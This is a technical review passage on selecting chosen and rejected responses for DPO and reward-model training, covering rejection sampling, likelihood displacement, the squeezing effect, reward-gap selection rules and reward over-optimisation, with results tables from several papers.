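Before most of this work, a Google team tried restraint of a different kind. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, objected that taking the top few of many samples trusts the reward model too much. Their method gives lower-scored responses a chance as well:

1. Train a ranking model on human preferences. It estimates the probability that one response beats another.
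2. Sample 64 responses to a prompt from the reference model.
3. Score each one by the log-odds that it beats a baseline response.
4. Go through the candidates and accept each with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r is its score and r_max is the highest score among candidates not yet accepted when the pass began.
5. Repeat until eight responses are in, then pair them up and let the ranking model label the chosen one in each pair.

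The number β in step 4 works as a temperature:

| Distance below the top score | Accepted at β = 5 | Accepted at β = 0.5 | Accepted at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 1 | 82% | 14% | practically never |
| 2 | 67% | 2% | practically never |

With a very large β, the method accepts everything, so it produces an ordinary sample from the reference model. As β approaches zero, it accepts only the top-scored candidate in each pass, so the eight accepted responses are the top eight of 64. At intermediate values of β, the accepted responses approximate the best solution to the KL-penalised objective. A single draw by this rule has the same distribution as the soft best-of-n of Khalaf and colleagues with λ = 1/β.

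The top-scored candidate is always the most likely to be accepted, so the rule does not set a ceiling on scores. The rejected response is also one of the eight accepted candidates, so the rule changes both responses in the pair and works as a soft floor on their scores.

Liu and colleagues tested it on summaries of Reddit posts and on dialogue, with a model of only 770 million parameters. They compared three sources of pairs: an existing human-labelled dataset, ordinary samples from the reference model labelled by the ranking model, and rejection-sampled responses labelled the same way. The first three result columns give win rates against a reference answer, according to the ranking model (the proxy), a larger gold model and a language-model judge. The last column gives how often human raters preferred each system among the three. All figures are for the DPO loss.

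| Task and source of pairs | Proxy | Gold | Judge | Human raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, human-labelled | 84.4 | 76.1 | 67.7 | 21% |
| Summaries, ordinary samples | 88.6 | 78.1 | 69.0 | 10% |
| Summaries, rejection-sampled | 92.4 | 82.2 | 71.9 | 48% |
| Dialogue, human-labelled | 51.6 | 36.1 | 24.0 | 15% |
| Dialogue, ordinary samples | 85.1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 22% |
| Dialogue, rejection-sampled | 86.9 | 59.2 | 41.0 | 31% |

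Rejection sampling did best on every measure, including human evaluation. But it was compared only with pairs that had undergone less selection. The comparison therefore shows that choosing higher-scoring responses helped, but not whether it helped to stop short of the highest-scoring ones.

Liu and colleagues compared β values of 0, 0.05, 0.5 and 5 on the summarisation task. The best was 0.5, ahead of β = 0, which keeps only the top eight of 64 responses. They measured only proxy reward, which over-optimisation would have raised, so this result can't be evidence about over-optimisation. It's more likely that β = 0 did worse because the top eight have similar scores. Pairs drawn from them offer little contrast, and a ranking model that agrees with human labels only 73% of the time would often mislabel them.

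Comparing ways to pair the responses gives more direct evidence. Pairing eight responses once gives four pairs, while a knockout tournament gives seven. The winner is the chosen response in three of those seven, so the training data rely more heavily on the top-scored response. With rejection-sampled responses, the tournament raised the proxy win rate from 92.4% to 93.4%, while the judge's figure fell from 71.9% to 71.7%. With eight ordinary samples, the proxy figure rose by 2.1 points and the judge's by 0.1. With all 64 samples, both rose by 2.2 points. In two of the three cases, extra weight on the winners improved the proxy figure but barely changed the judge's. The differences are small, but they go in the direction that a supporter of restraint would predict.

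Liu and colleagues trained the gold model on the same human comparisons as the proxy, so the two aren't fully independent and can share errors. When they trained on the human-labelled summaries with a hinge loss that leaves out the reference model, the proxy and gold win rates were 86.9% and 79.8%, both higher than with DPO, but the judge's win rate was 7 points lower. Human raters also disagreed with all three automatic measures about ordinary samples, ranking the system trained on them last on summaries. The human ratings are the best evidence in the paper, but they don't cover the β sweep or the tournament.

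### Chosen responses worse than the model's own

Training on mediocre chosen responses can still improve a model if each is paired with a worse one. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) started from UltraFeedback and removed every response written by a model about as good as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or better. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on what remained. Supervised training on the chosen responses lowered its average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, as one would expect from imitating weaker models. DPO on the same chosen responses, each paired with a worse one, raised the average from 63.9 to 64.5.

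Geng and colleagues argue that the difference in quality within a pair (the "delta") can be enough to improve a model, even when neither response is better than what the model already writes. In one controlled test, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own responses to those of a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family. The chosen responses could not exceed the model's current ability, yet its average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Reversing the pairs lowered it to 63.2. Both changes are small but in the expected direction.

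Another test was based on the number of bold section headings in a response. The 3-billion-parameter model averaged 5.9 headings per response before training.

| Training | Headings in chosen | Headings in rejected | Headings written afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

Training on a preference for three headings over two led the model to turn nearly every word into a heading, even though every chosen response had fewer headings than the model's own average. Geng and colleagues present this as a success, since they wanted more headings, but it is a warning for a developer who hopes that moderate chosen responses will produce a moderate model. If headings were a feature the scorer wrongly rewards, a ceiling on headings in the chosen responses would not have prevented this result, because three is well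 below any ceiling a developer would set.

Part of the reason is that training on one response also changes the probability of similar ones. Kim and colleagues measured this by taking one training step on one pair. The chosen response became more likely, and so did a light rewording of it that was not in the data, while the probability of an unrelated response hardly changed. In the same way, every pair reinforces a feature that separates chosen from rejected responses across the whole dataset.

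Geng and colleagues then tried the idea at full scale, on the same starting model that Pan and colleagues used. That model's developers had built the preference data for Tülu 3 by collecting responses to 271,000 prompts from models of up to about 70 billion parameters. GPT-4o scored the responses, at a cost of roughly $10,000, and the highest-scored response to each prompt became the chosen one. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but used a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write every chosen response and a 1.5-billion-parameter one to write every rejected response, without scoring any of them. The resulting model matched Tülu 3 on a suite of 11 benchmarks. Geng and colleagues report that the chosen responses only had to be not much worse than the starting model's own, and that above that threshold, the size of the difference between the chosen and rejected responses mattered most.

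No scorer is involved in selecting the pairs, so the benchmarks are independent of the selection. The recipe also avoids selecting for a reward model's errors, although the trained model can still learn any habit that distinguishes the larger Qwen model from the smaller one. The result shows that a developer can do without top-scored chosen responses, but not that such responses do harm, since Tülu 3 used them and did equally well.

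### Quality and direction

Pan and colleagues think it unreasonable to expect a model to end up much better than the chosen responses it trained on, but Geng and colleagues report that this happened. The two claims are easier to reconcile if the chosen response gives the model an example of how to answer, and its contrast with the rejected response gives a direction in which to change.

How useful a chosen response is as an example depends on how it compares with the model's own answers. Supervised training gives a rough measure of this because it uses the example alone. In Pan and colleagues' UltraFeedback data, supervised training on the best responses worked nearly as well as DPO, so those responses were evidently far better than the model's own. Liu and colleagues took their chosen summaries from the model itself, and supervised training on the top-scored ones reached a judged win rate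 of only 53.8%, against 69.0% for DPO on pairs of ordinary samples. In Geng and colleagues' first experiment, where the chosen responses came from weaker models, the examples did harm and all the benefit came from the contrast with the rejected responses.

The direction of the preference was also useful in Pan and colleagues' data. Training on their least promising dataset, which had poor chosen responses and a narrow quality gap, still raised the win rate from 12.7% to 21.3%, but MMLU barely changed and IFEval fell by 2 points. A model trained to prefer a bad answer over a worse one may learn to avoid faults that it rarely has, which would also explain the threshold that Geng and colleagues found.

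The two papers still disagree about how much the gap between chosen and rejected responses matters. Pan and colleagues found that it hardly mattered once the chosen responses were fixed, whereas Geng and colleagues found it decisive above the threshold. Both used the same starting model, so their results probably differ because of the data. Pan and colleagues mixed responses from many models and defined the gap by reward-model score. Geng and colleagues took all the chosen responses in a dataset from one model and all the rejected ones from another, so a larger gap in their data means a larger difference in ability between the two models.

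For over-optimisation, the important point is that a ceiling acts mainly on the example. Suppose that a reward model overrates some feature, such as headings, and that the feature and the score are jointly normal across responses. The expected difference in headings between the chosen and the rejected response is then

(correlation of headings with score) × (SD of headings) × (gap in SDs of score)

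In this formula, the chosen response's score matters only through its gap from the rejected response's score. In a pool of 200 with the rejected response at −2 SD, choosing a response at +2 SD instead of the maximum narrows the gap from about 4.75 to 4 SDs, so the pairs differ by 16% less in headings. The same formula applies to true quality, so that difference also shrinks by 16%. Capping the chosen response's score therefore weakens the useful and harmful signals equally, and the trained model learns the same mixture of the two, perhaps more slowly. A cap improves the mixture only if the reward model's errors are worse among the highest-scoring responses than elsewhere.

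### A test of the middle band

None of these experiments both took chosen responses from a middle band and tracked gold reward throughout training. Xiao and colleagues came closest with their grid, but they measured only a judge's win rate at the end of each run.

A direct test would build several datasets from the same large pool of responses to each prompt, say 64. The chosen response would be the top-scored one in the first dataset, a random one from between the 90th and 98th percentiles in the second, and a random one from between the 60th and 80th in the third. All three would use the same rejected response for each prompt. Because choosing a lower-scored response also narrows the score gap between the pair, the test would also need versions that adjust the rejected response to keep the gap constant.

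The researchers would train each model at the same β, with several random seeds and frequent checkpoints. At every checkpoint they would sample new responses and record the KL divergence from the reference model, the proxy reward and the gold reward. The gold reward would have to come from human raters or from a model trained on different comparisons, because Liu and colleagues' proxy and gold models agreed so closely. The researchers should also repeat the test with a deliberately poor scorer, such as a small one trained on few comparisons, because a ceiling could help most in that case.

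The models should be compared by the highest gold reward each reaches at any checkpoint. A model trained on the middle band might start to decline later only because it learns more slowly, and a developer could get the same effect by stopping the ordinary run early. A higher peak, or more gold reward at the same KL divergence, would be a real advantage of the ceiling.

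## How bad the rejected response should be, and how wide the gap

Changing the rejected response made little difference in Pan and colleagues' experiments, whereas setting a minimum score for it gave the clearest gain in Xiao and colleagues' grid. The worst response Pan and colleagues rejected was the lowest-scored of five, while Xiao and colleagues went down to the lowest-scored of 200 or 400, so a low score may do harm only when it is extreme. DPO's gradient suggests that a rejected response can also do harm by being too improbable under the model or too similar to the chosen response.

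### Pushing down what is already improbable

For a single pair, a DPO training step moves the model's parameters in the direction

β(1 − σ(m)) · (∇ log π_θ(y_w | x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_l | x))

where m is the margin and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the parameters. The first term raises the probability of the chosen response and the second lowers that of the rejected one. Both have the same weight, 1 − σ(m), which shrinks as the margin grows.

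*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) studies where the probability goes when the second term lowers a token's probability. A language model gives every possible next token a number, its logit. It turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results. If token i has current probability π_i, a step of size η against token l lowers the logit of l by η(1 − π_l) and raises the logit of every other token i by ηπ_i. The most probable of the other tokens therefore gains the most.

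The table shows one such step, with η = 1, for a model that has only four possible answers.

| Answer | Before | After rejecting D | After rejecting B | After rejecting A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 71% | 80% | 45% |
| B | 25% | 21% | 9% | 36% |
| C | 10% | 7% | 8% | 12% |
| D | 5% | 1% | 4% | 6% |

Rejecting the improbable answer D lowers its probability by about 4 points but raises that of A, the most probable answer, by 11. The other 7 points come from B and C, even though neither was rejected. Ren and Sutherland call this the "squeezing effect" and show that it gets worse as the rejected answer becomes less probable. Rejecting A instead makes all the other answers more probable.

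The push on the rejected token also doesn't weaken as that token becomes less likely, because the factor 1 − π_l approaches 1. The corresponding factor for a chosen token approaches 0 as that token becomes certain. Only the shared weight 1 − σ(m) eventually stops the push on the rejected token.

The chosen response partly protects against squeezing. At the first token where the two responses differ, the model predicts both tokens from the same context, so the ηπ_i terms cancel and only the chosen and rejected logits move. After that token, the contexts differ, so the terms no longer cancel. Because the network shares parameters across contexts, squeezing in the rejected response can then affect other responses too.

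Ren and Sutherland tested this on models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, using 5,000 preference pairs and tracking the log-probabilities of many responses. During DPO, the chosen response, the rejected response and rewordings of both became less probable. The sequence made up of the model's most probable token at each position of the chosen response became more probable. Its average log-probability rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes over the data. A model's most probable text is not necessarily good, and concentrating probability on it can lead to repeated phrases.

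They also tried running supervised training on both the chosen and the rejected responses before DPO, so that the rejected ones were no longer improbable. Before DPO, this model won 47% of comparisons with an ordinary one, according to both ChatGPT and Claude. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% according to ChatGPT and 60% according to Claude. The result supports the proposed mechanism, but four to eight passes are more than most developers use, and the extra passes give squeezing more time to build up.

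Later work supports this. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) traces squeezing in models that handle both images and text to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model already tells apart from the chosen ones. Easy negatives have a small loss, but their contribution to the gradient can stay large and noisy. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes squeezing to the model's errors growing along the directions in which the loss curves most sharply.

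Squeezing may explain why the worst of 200 responses makes a poor rejected response, but this is uncertain because the model wrote that response itself. Its tokens need not be improbable, even though such a low score is rare. Squeezing would occur if low scores often came from unlikely tokens, for example in garbled text, but Xiao and colleagues did not report these probabilities. The risk of squeezing should be greater when another model wrote the rejected responses, as in Pan and colleagues' data. But rejecting the worst of five gave the best win rate there, so squeezing can't have done much harm in that experiment.

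### Pairs that are too similar

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) found a serious problem with pairs in which the rejected response is nearly as good as the chosen one. The paper studied "likelihood displacement", in which the DPO loss falls while the chosen responses become less probable. Displacement is harmless only if the lost probability goes to responses about as good as the chosen one.

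Razin and colleagues reduced the problem to one prompt that asked the model to say in one word whether it agreed with a statement. They first trained each model to give the preferred word, then ran DPO on a single pair. When they trained a 1-billion-parameter model to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1% at its lowest, and the probability of "Yes" rose. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 99% to 3%, but this was harmless because the words that became more likely were mostly spelling variants such as "yes".

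The explanation lies in how the model represents words. Each token z has a vector W_z, and its logit is the inner product of W_z with a vector h that represents the context. If training adjusts h, one DPO step moves it along W_w − W_l, so each token's logit changes in proportion to

W_z · (W_w − W_l)

Suppose the first coordinate of a word's vector stands for agreement and the second for emphasis. Let "Yes" be (1, 0), "No" (−1, 0) and "Never" (−1.5, 1). Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves h along (0.5, −1), which changes the logits by +0.5 for "Yes", −0.5 for "No" and −1.75 for "Never". If the model started with 85% "No", 10% "Yes" and 5% "Never", it now gives 75%, 24% and 1%. The loss has fallen because "No" gained on "Never", but the main effect is a move towards "Yes". Subtracting one negative word's vector from the other cancels the meaning they share, which is most of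 it, and leaves a direction that has little to do with saying no.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity measure, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let H_w and H_l be the sums of the context vectors over all tokens of the chosen and the rejected response. Then

CHES = H_w · H_l − ‖H_w‖²

A higher CHES score means that the two responses in a pair are more similar. Models were trained on sets of 512 pairs from different parts of the CHES ranking. The chosen responses became more probable in the low-scoring sets and less probable in the high-scoring ones. Across the UltraFeedback sets, the fall was always larger where the scores were higher. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict this fall, so two responses can look quite different as text and still be too similar for the model.

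Their last experiment shows how much this can matter. They sampled two responses to each unsafe prompt from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. They preferred refusals to non-refusals and used a reward model to break ties. For more than 70% of prompts, both responses were refusals. The only aim of the DPO training was to make the model refuse, but its refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Gemma-2B-IT's rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%.

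Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised the refusal rate instead. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but larger shares again lowered the refusal rate. Adding a supervised loss on the chosen responses also prevented the decline, though it raised refusals less than filtering did.

This failure differs from over-optimisation because the models got worse on the same criterion that decided the labels, so it can be explained without any exploitation of the scorer. The experiment supports requiring a minimum score gap when selecting pairs, since that rule removes pairs such as two refusals separated only by a reward model's tie-break. However, a score gap is only a rough substitute for CHES, because two responses can have similar scores but otherwise be very different.

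### Two meanings of "gap"

Recommendations about how wide the gap should be are hard to compare because researchers measure it in two ways. Some use the difference in proxy reward, which comes from an external scorer, and others use the difference in implicit reward, which measures how strongly a trained model already prefers the chosen response. Every implicit gap is zero when DPO starts, so a developer who wants to select by it must take the gaps from another model or wait until training is under way.

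Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, compared an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that had already gone through preference training with its earlier version, and used the comparison to rank the pairs in four public datasets by implicit reward gap. They then trained a different model, the Tülu 3 starting model that Pan and colleagues used, on the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps. The table gives length-controlled win rates in per cent.

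| Dataset | Smallest-gap tenth | Random tenth | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.9 | 16.6 | 17.8 |
| Skywork | 20.6 | 19.6 | 18.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4 | 17.5 | 18.4 |
| RLHFlow | 19.9 | 18.6 | 18.7 |

Training on the tenth of pairs with the smallest gaps beat training on a random tenth by 0.9 to 1.3 points on every dataset. Each difference is smaller than its standard error of about 2 points, so the evidence for choosing small gaps is that they did better every time. A random tenth also did nearly as well as the full data on average, so scores on this benchmark depend only weakly on which pairs are chosen.

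Qi and colleagues justify the rule by arguing that hard pairs give stronger gradients, because the weight 1 − σ(m) is larger when the gap is small. But they measured the gap with the borrowed model, and the model they trained gives every pair the same weight at the start. They also ranked pairs by signed gap, so they first selected pairs for which the borrowed model scores the rejected response higher. They exclude such pairs from their theory as undesirable.

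*Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reaches the opposite recommendation by theory alone. It argues that DPO converges faster on pairs with large gaps in both the reward and the model's probabilities, as long as the two agree. The theorem as printed doesn't support this, because it multiplies the sampling rate of wide-gap pairs by a factor μ between 0 and 1, which makes them rarer and worsens the bound on convergence. The argument works with μ above 1, but "convergence" means only that the gradients become small. They become small on wide-gap pairs because DPO has little left to change there, which is why Qi and colleagues leave those pairs out. Neither argument shows which pairs lead to better answers.

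### Keeping the pairs the model already agrees with

Ko, Dingliwal and colleagues (2025), in *SeRA*, also select pairs by implicit gap, but keep those with the widest gaps. They train the model once on all pairs, measure the model's implicit gap for each pair, and drop the pairs with small gaps before training continues. They reason that neural networks learn the main pattern in the data first and memorise noise later, so a pair with a small gap after the first pass is more likely to be ambiguous or mislabelled.

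Across four model families, four losses and four datasets, selecting pairs by implicit gap gave higher win rates against the starting model than using all pairs, selecting by GPT-4's scores or selecting by the reference model's log-probabilities. Claude 3 judged the responses.

Their most relevant measurement concerns response length, which a model can learn to reward in place of quality. They trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback and measured how well length and GPT-4's score each predicted its implicit reward for the chosen responses. With their rule, length predicted the reward less well than with any other method, while GPT-4's score predicted it as well as with no selection. Selecting by GPT-4's scores did not reduce the dependence on length, perhaps because GPT-4 favours long answers. This test is more informative about over-optimisation than a benchmark score because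 it measures a known error directly. But it covers only responses already in the dataset, so it does not show whether the trained model's own answers became longer.

SeRA also creates new pairs during training. The current model writes several responses to a prompt, and those with the highest and lowest implicit rewards become the chosen and rejected responses. This is max–min selection in which the model scores its own responses, so if it has already learned to prefer long answers, no external signal corrects that preference.

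### Combining the two gaps

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*, use both gaps in one rule. They wanted a model to write in the style of a particular user, and asked which pair would make a DPO step raise the expected score q the most. To first order, the improvement is the inner product of two directions: the one in which q rises fastest, and the one in which DPO moves the parameters. Assume that the gradients of the two responses have the same squared length C and are at right angles to each other. If the model is also still close to the one that wrote the candidates, the improvement is approximately

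Cβ(1 − σ(m)) · (q(y_w) − q(y_l))

The best pair therefore has a wide external gap and a small or negative implicit gap. If two pairs have the same external gap, one with an implicit gap of −2 counts 7.4 times as much as one with an implicit gap of +2.

Assuming that the two gradients are at right angles removes the similarity problem from the calculation. If they instead have a correlation ρ, the same steps give an extra factor of 1 − ρ, so the model learns less from pairs whose gradients are similar. Razin and colleagues found that more than 99% of the inner products between context vectors were positive for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback. Those vectors are only one part of the gradients, but the finding makes the assumption doubtful.

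Jin and colleagues tested their rule with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on four writing tasks, with ten candidates per prompt. They scored responses with ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a response shares with the text the user wrote. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores, which count single words, on new prompts.

| Pairs used for DPO | Abstracts | Product reviews | Headlines | Book reviews |
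|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 0.367 | 0.441 | 0.224 | 0.308 |
| User's text against a model sample | 0.249 | 0.327 | 0.164 | 0.332 |
| Highest against lowest implicit reward | 0.417 | 0.464 | 0.196 | 0.339 |
| Widest external gap | 0.448 | 0.496 | 0.251 | 0.383 |
| Widest external gap, weighted by implicit gap | 0.448 | 0.499 | 0.264 | 0.386 |

Nearly all the gain comes from picking the pair with the widest external gap, which is ordinary max–min selection from a pool of ten. Weighting by the implicit gap gave a noticeable further gain only for headlines. Without an external score, pairing the responses with the highest and lowest implicit reward made headlines worse than they were before DPO. Methods that create pairs as SeRA does may have the same problem.

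In the second row, the chosen responses were the users' own texts, the best possible by this measure, and the gaps were the widest. Yet DPO on these pairs lowered the score on three of the four tasks. A good chosen response and a wide gap were evidently not enough when a person wrote one response and a model wrote the other. A model can distinguish the two responses by many features unrelated to the user's style. Supervised training had already made the users' texts more probable, so squeezing may also have contributed to the lower scores.

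ROUGE both selected the pairs and measured the results, so the experiment has no separate gold reward. It shows that max–min selection can work well when the scorer is right by definition, but it doesn't test a scorer that makes mistakes.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the conflict may come from β. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ξ-DPO*, reprint win rates from the developers of an earlier method, β-DPO, who trained on narrow-gap and wide-gap data at three values of β:

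| Data | β = 0.1 | β = 0.3 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow gap | 43% | 37% | 33% |
| Wide gap | 7% | 28% | 31% |

At β = 0.1 the narrow gap looks far better, while at β = 0.5 the two gaps perform almost equally well. Fan and colleagues explain that a larger β implicitly filters the pairs. Once the log-probability ratio between the two responses has shifted by 20 in favour of the chosen one, the weight 1 − σ(m) is 0.12 at β = 0.1 but only 0.00005 at β = 0.5, so with the larger β that pair has almost no further effect on training.

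This may also be why max–min selection from large pools did the least harm to the one model that Xiao and colleagues trained at a larger β. Jin and colleagues used β = 1 and had no trouble with max–min selection, though their pools were also much smaller. A recommended gap is therefore of little use unless it comes with a value of β.

Filtering pairs by their external gap also changes the chosen responses. If both responses in a pair are random draws from a normal distribution of scores, the chosen one lies on average half the gap above the mean. Widening the gap from 1 to 3 standard deviations therefore raises the average chosen score from 0.5 to 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. Part of the benefit attributed to wide gaps may come from the chosen responses being better. That would fit Pan and colleagues' finding that a wider gap hardly helped once the chosen responses were held fixed.

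The two rules for implicit gaps conflict more directly, and the accuracy of the labels matters here. If one label in ten is wrong, and a model's implicit gap averages +1 on correctly labelled pairs and −1 on mislabelled ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, then about 60% of pairs are mislabelled in the tenth with the smallest gaps, compared with fewer than one in a thousand in the tenth with the widest. Qi and colleagues' models could hardly have matched those trained on all pairs if most of the labels on their selected pairs had been wrong, so the pairs with the smallest gaps in their datasets were probably hard more often than mislabelled. Ko and colleagues may have had noisier labels, or their smaller models may have coped less well with hard pairs.

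For over-optimisation, this difference matters more than the benchmark scores. Suppose a reward model gives its top score to a bad response, which becomes the chosen one. If the model being trained has learned reasonable preferences elsewhere, it will tend to rank that pair the other way, giving it a negative implicit gap. Qi and colleagues' rule would keep the pair, Jin and colleagues' rule would favour it because the external gap is also wide, and Ko and colleagues' rule would probably drop it. But the implicit gap is also negative when the reward model is right and the model being trained is wrong. Dropping both kinds of pair protects the model being trained from the reward model's errors but leaves its own errors uncorrected.

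None of these studies tracked proxy and gold reward during training, so none measured whether its rule reduces over-optimisation. Razin and colleagues measured refusals, and Ko and colleagues measured the dependence on length. The other experiments report only final scores or win rates. A developer can learn more by having people read a small sample of pairs with a wide external gap and a negative implicit gap. If the readers mostly agree with the scorer's ranking, these are the pairs to train on. If they mostly agree with the model's ranking, the scorer needs to be fixed before anyone adjusts the gap.

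## Choosing pairs to train a reward model

Developers can also use selected pairs to train a reward model, then optimise a language model against it. This extra stage changes the effect of a ceiling. As optimisation continues, the language model produces higher-scoring responses, and the reward model has to score responses that its training pairs hardly cover.

Suppose longer answers are better up to about 400 words and worse beyond that, but an existing scorer gives its highest scores to answers longer than 400 words. A ceiling on scores would remove those answers from the pairs. In the remaining pairs, the longer answer would usually win, so a new reward model would learn to favour length and would probably keep rewarding it past 400 words. Including the long answers with the old scorer's labels would have the same effect. To learn where the benefit ends, the new reward model needs pairs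 in which a better judge compares long answers with shorter ones.

Randomly sampled pairs contain few top-scoring responses even without a ceiling. In 10,000 such pairs, about 400 of the 20,000 responses score above the 98th percentile. Only about 14 score above the 99.93rd percentile, which is the median percentile for the best of 1,000 samples.

### How much the top of the range matters

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, calculate how errors in different parts of the score range affect a fully optimised model. They assume that the gold reward of the starting model's responses is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the proxy reward has the same distribution but may rank the responses differently. If the language model solves the KL-penalised objective exactly, its KL divergence depends only on β, and its average gold reward is

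∫₀¹ g(u) · exp(u/β) du / (β(exp(1/β) − 1))

where g(u) is the gold reward of a response with proxy reward u. The factor exp(u/β) gives high proxy scores far more weight than low ones. At β = 0.1, the top tenth of the scores carries 63% of the weight and the bottom half less than 1%.

The table applies this formula to a perfect scorer and three faulty ones. Zhang and colleagues consider the first two faults, and the third resembles the earlier example of exploits.

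| β | KL divergence | No errors | Top tenth in reverse order | Top tenth correct, rest reversed | Worst 1% ranked at the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| 0.02 | 2.9 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| 0.005 | 4.3 | 0.995 | 0.905 | 0.995 | 0.14 |

A reward model needs to be accurate across most of the range of responses when optimisation is light, but only among the best responses when it is stronger. Zhang and colleagues conclude that over-optimisation comes mainly from the reward model's failure to distinguish excellent responses from merely great ones.

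The table supports only part of that conclusion. Reversing the top tenth lowers gold reward only slightly, because the response the model ends up favouring is still at the 90th percentile. Gold reward collapses only when bad responses have the highest scores. The formula weights responses by proxy reward, so the result depends on whether the responses the scorer ranks highest are good. A developer who compares only excellent responses with great ones may never find a bad response that the scorer ranks above both.

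### Training on the best and worst of 64

Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024), in *West-of-N*, apply max–min selection to reward-model training. Their method works as follows:

1. Train a base preference model on human comparisons. It reads two responses and estimates the probability that one is better.
2. Sample N responses to each new prompt from the language model, and run a knockout tournament to find approximately the best and the worst.
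3. Optionally, keep only the pairs on which the base model is most confident, or those whose responses are most probable under the language model. Performance on a validation set determines the cut-off.
4. Train a new reward model on equal numbers of human-labelled and new pairs.

One experiment used models with 11 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. The base model learned from half of the human comparisons, and the prompts for the new pairs came from the other half. The table shows each reward model's accuracy on held-out human comparisons and how often the response it scored highest out of 64 beat an ordinary response, according to a separate model trained on other human preferences. All figures are percentages.

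| Pairs added to the human data | Accuracy | Win rate of best-of-64 pick |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.9 | 85.2 |
| Two random responses | 70.2 | 85.0 |
| Best of 64 against a random response | 69.5 | 87.0 |
| Best of 64 against worst of 64 | 72.5 | 90.4 |

Replacing the worst response with a random one acts as a very high floor, and it lowered both figures by about 3 points. In Xiao and colleagues' DPO experiments, by contrast, rejecting the lowest-scored response did harm. Label accuracy probably explains part of the difference, since the base model is more likely to mislabel a pair when the two responses are closer in quality. Also, a reward model only has to rank responses, so training it on an odd failure can't squeeze a language model's probabilities. The worst of 64 responses is on average only about 2.35 standard deviations below the mean, close to the floor that worked best for DPO.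 Pace and colleagues did not test a moderate floor like that one.

They support the method with a theorem. If the base model's preference probabilities are within ε of the truth for every pair, then as N grows, the best–worst pair has the correct label with a probability of at least 1 − 2ε. For ε = 0.1, that is at least 80%. But the theorem assumes that the most dangerous errors don't occur. If the base model is 95% sure that an exploit beats a good answer that people would always prefer, its error on that pair is 0.95, which is too large for the theorem to give any guarantee.

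The confidence filter doesn't remove such a pair either, because it keeps the pairs on which the base model is most confident. It mainly removes near-ties, which improved both accuracy and best-of-64 picks. Filtering by probability under the language model improved accuracy less but improved the picks more. That filter might also remove exploits, if they tend to be unusual text.

Pace and colleagues looked for signs of reward hacking as N grew and found none up to 64. At that size, they would probably have noticed exploits that made up 1% of responses, since these would score highest in 47% of the pools, but exploits that made up one in 10,000 would do so in fewer than 1%. The new reward models also produced better language models after reinforcement learning, even though Pace and colleagues always kept the checkpoint with the highest proxy reward. This is encouraging, but without gold reward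 at every checkpoint, it doesn't show when decline would begin.

### Keeping only clear preferences

Other researchers start from existing human comparisons and discard those with small differences. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) train an initial reward model on all pairs, measure the absolute difference between the scores it gives the two responses in each pair, and keep the pairs with the largest differences. They then train a new reward model on those pairs.

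They asked GPT-4 to judge 512 pairs, 12 times each, from HH-RLHF, a dataset of human comparisons from the AI company Anthropic. GPT-4 agreed with the human label less than half the time on the 20% of pairs with the smallest differences, and 83% of the time on the 20% with the largest.

After reinforcement learning, GPT-4 compared each language model's answers with the dataset's chosen responses. The table gives win rates in per cent for the best result under each rule:

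| Language model | All pairs | Random subset | Largest differences | Share kept by the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8 | 61.5 | 69.9 | 40% |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1 | 80.5 | 89.8 | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3 | 68.8 | 75.0 | 50% |

Each figure is based on 512 answers, so the standard errors are about 2 points or less. Reporting the best result from several shares of the data makes the gains look somewhat larger than they are, but the filter beat random selection at nearly every share. Results usually got worse when Lin and colleagues kept less than about half of the data. They suggest that the reward model then learned too simple a preference.

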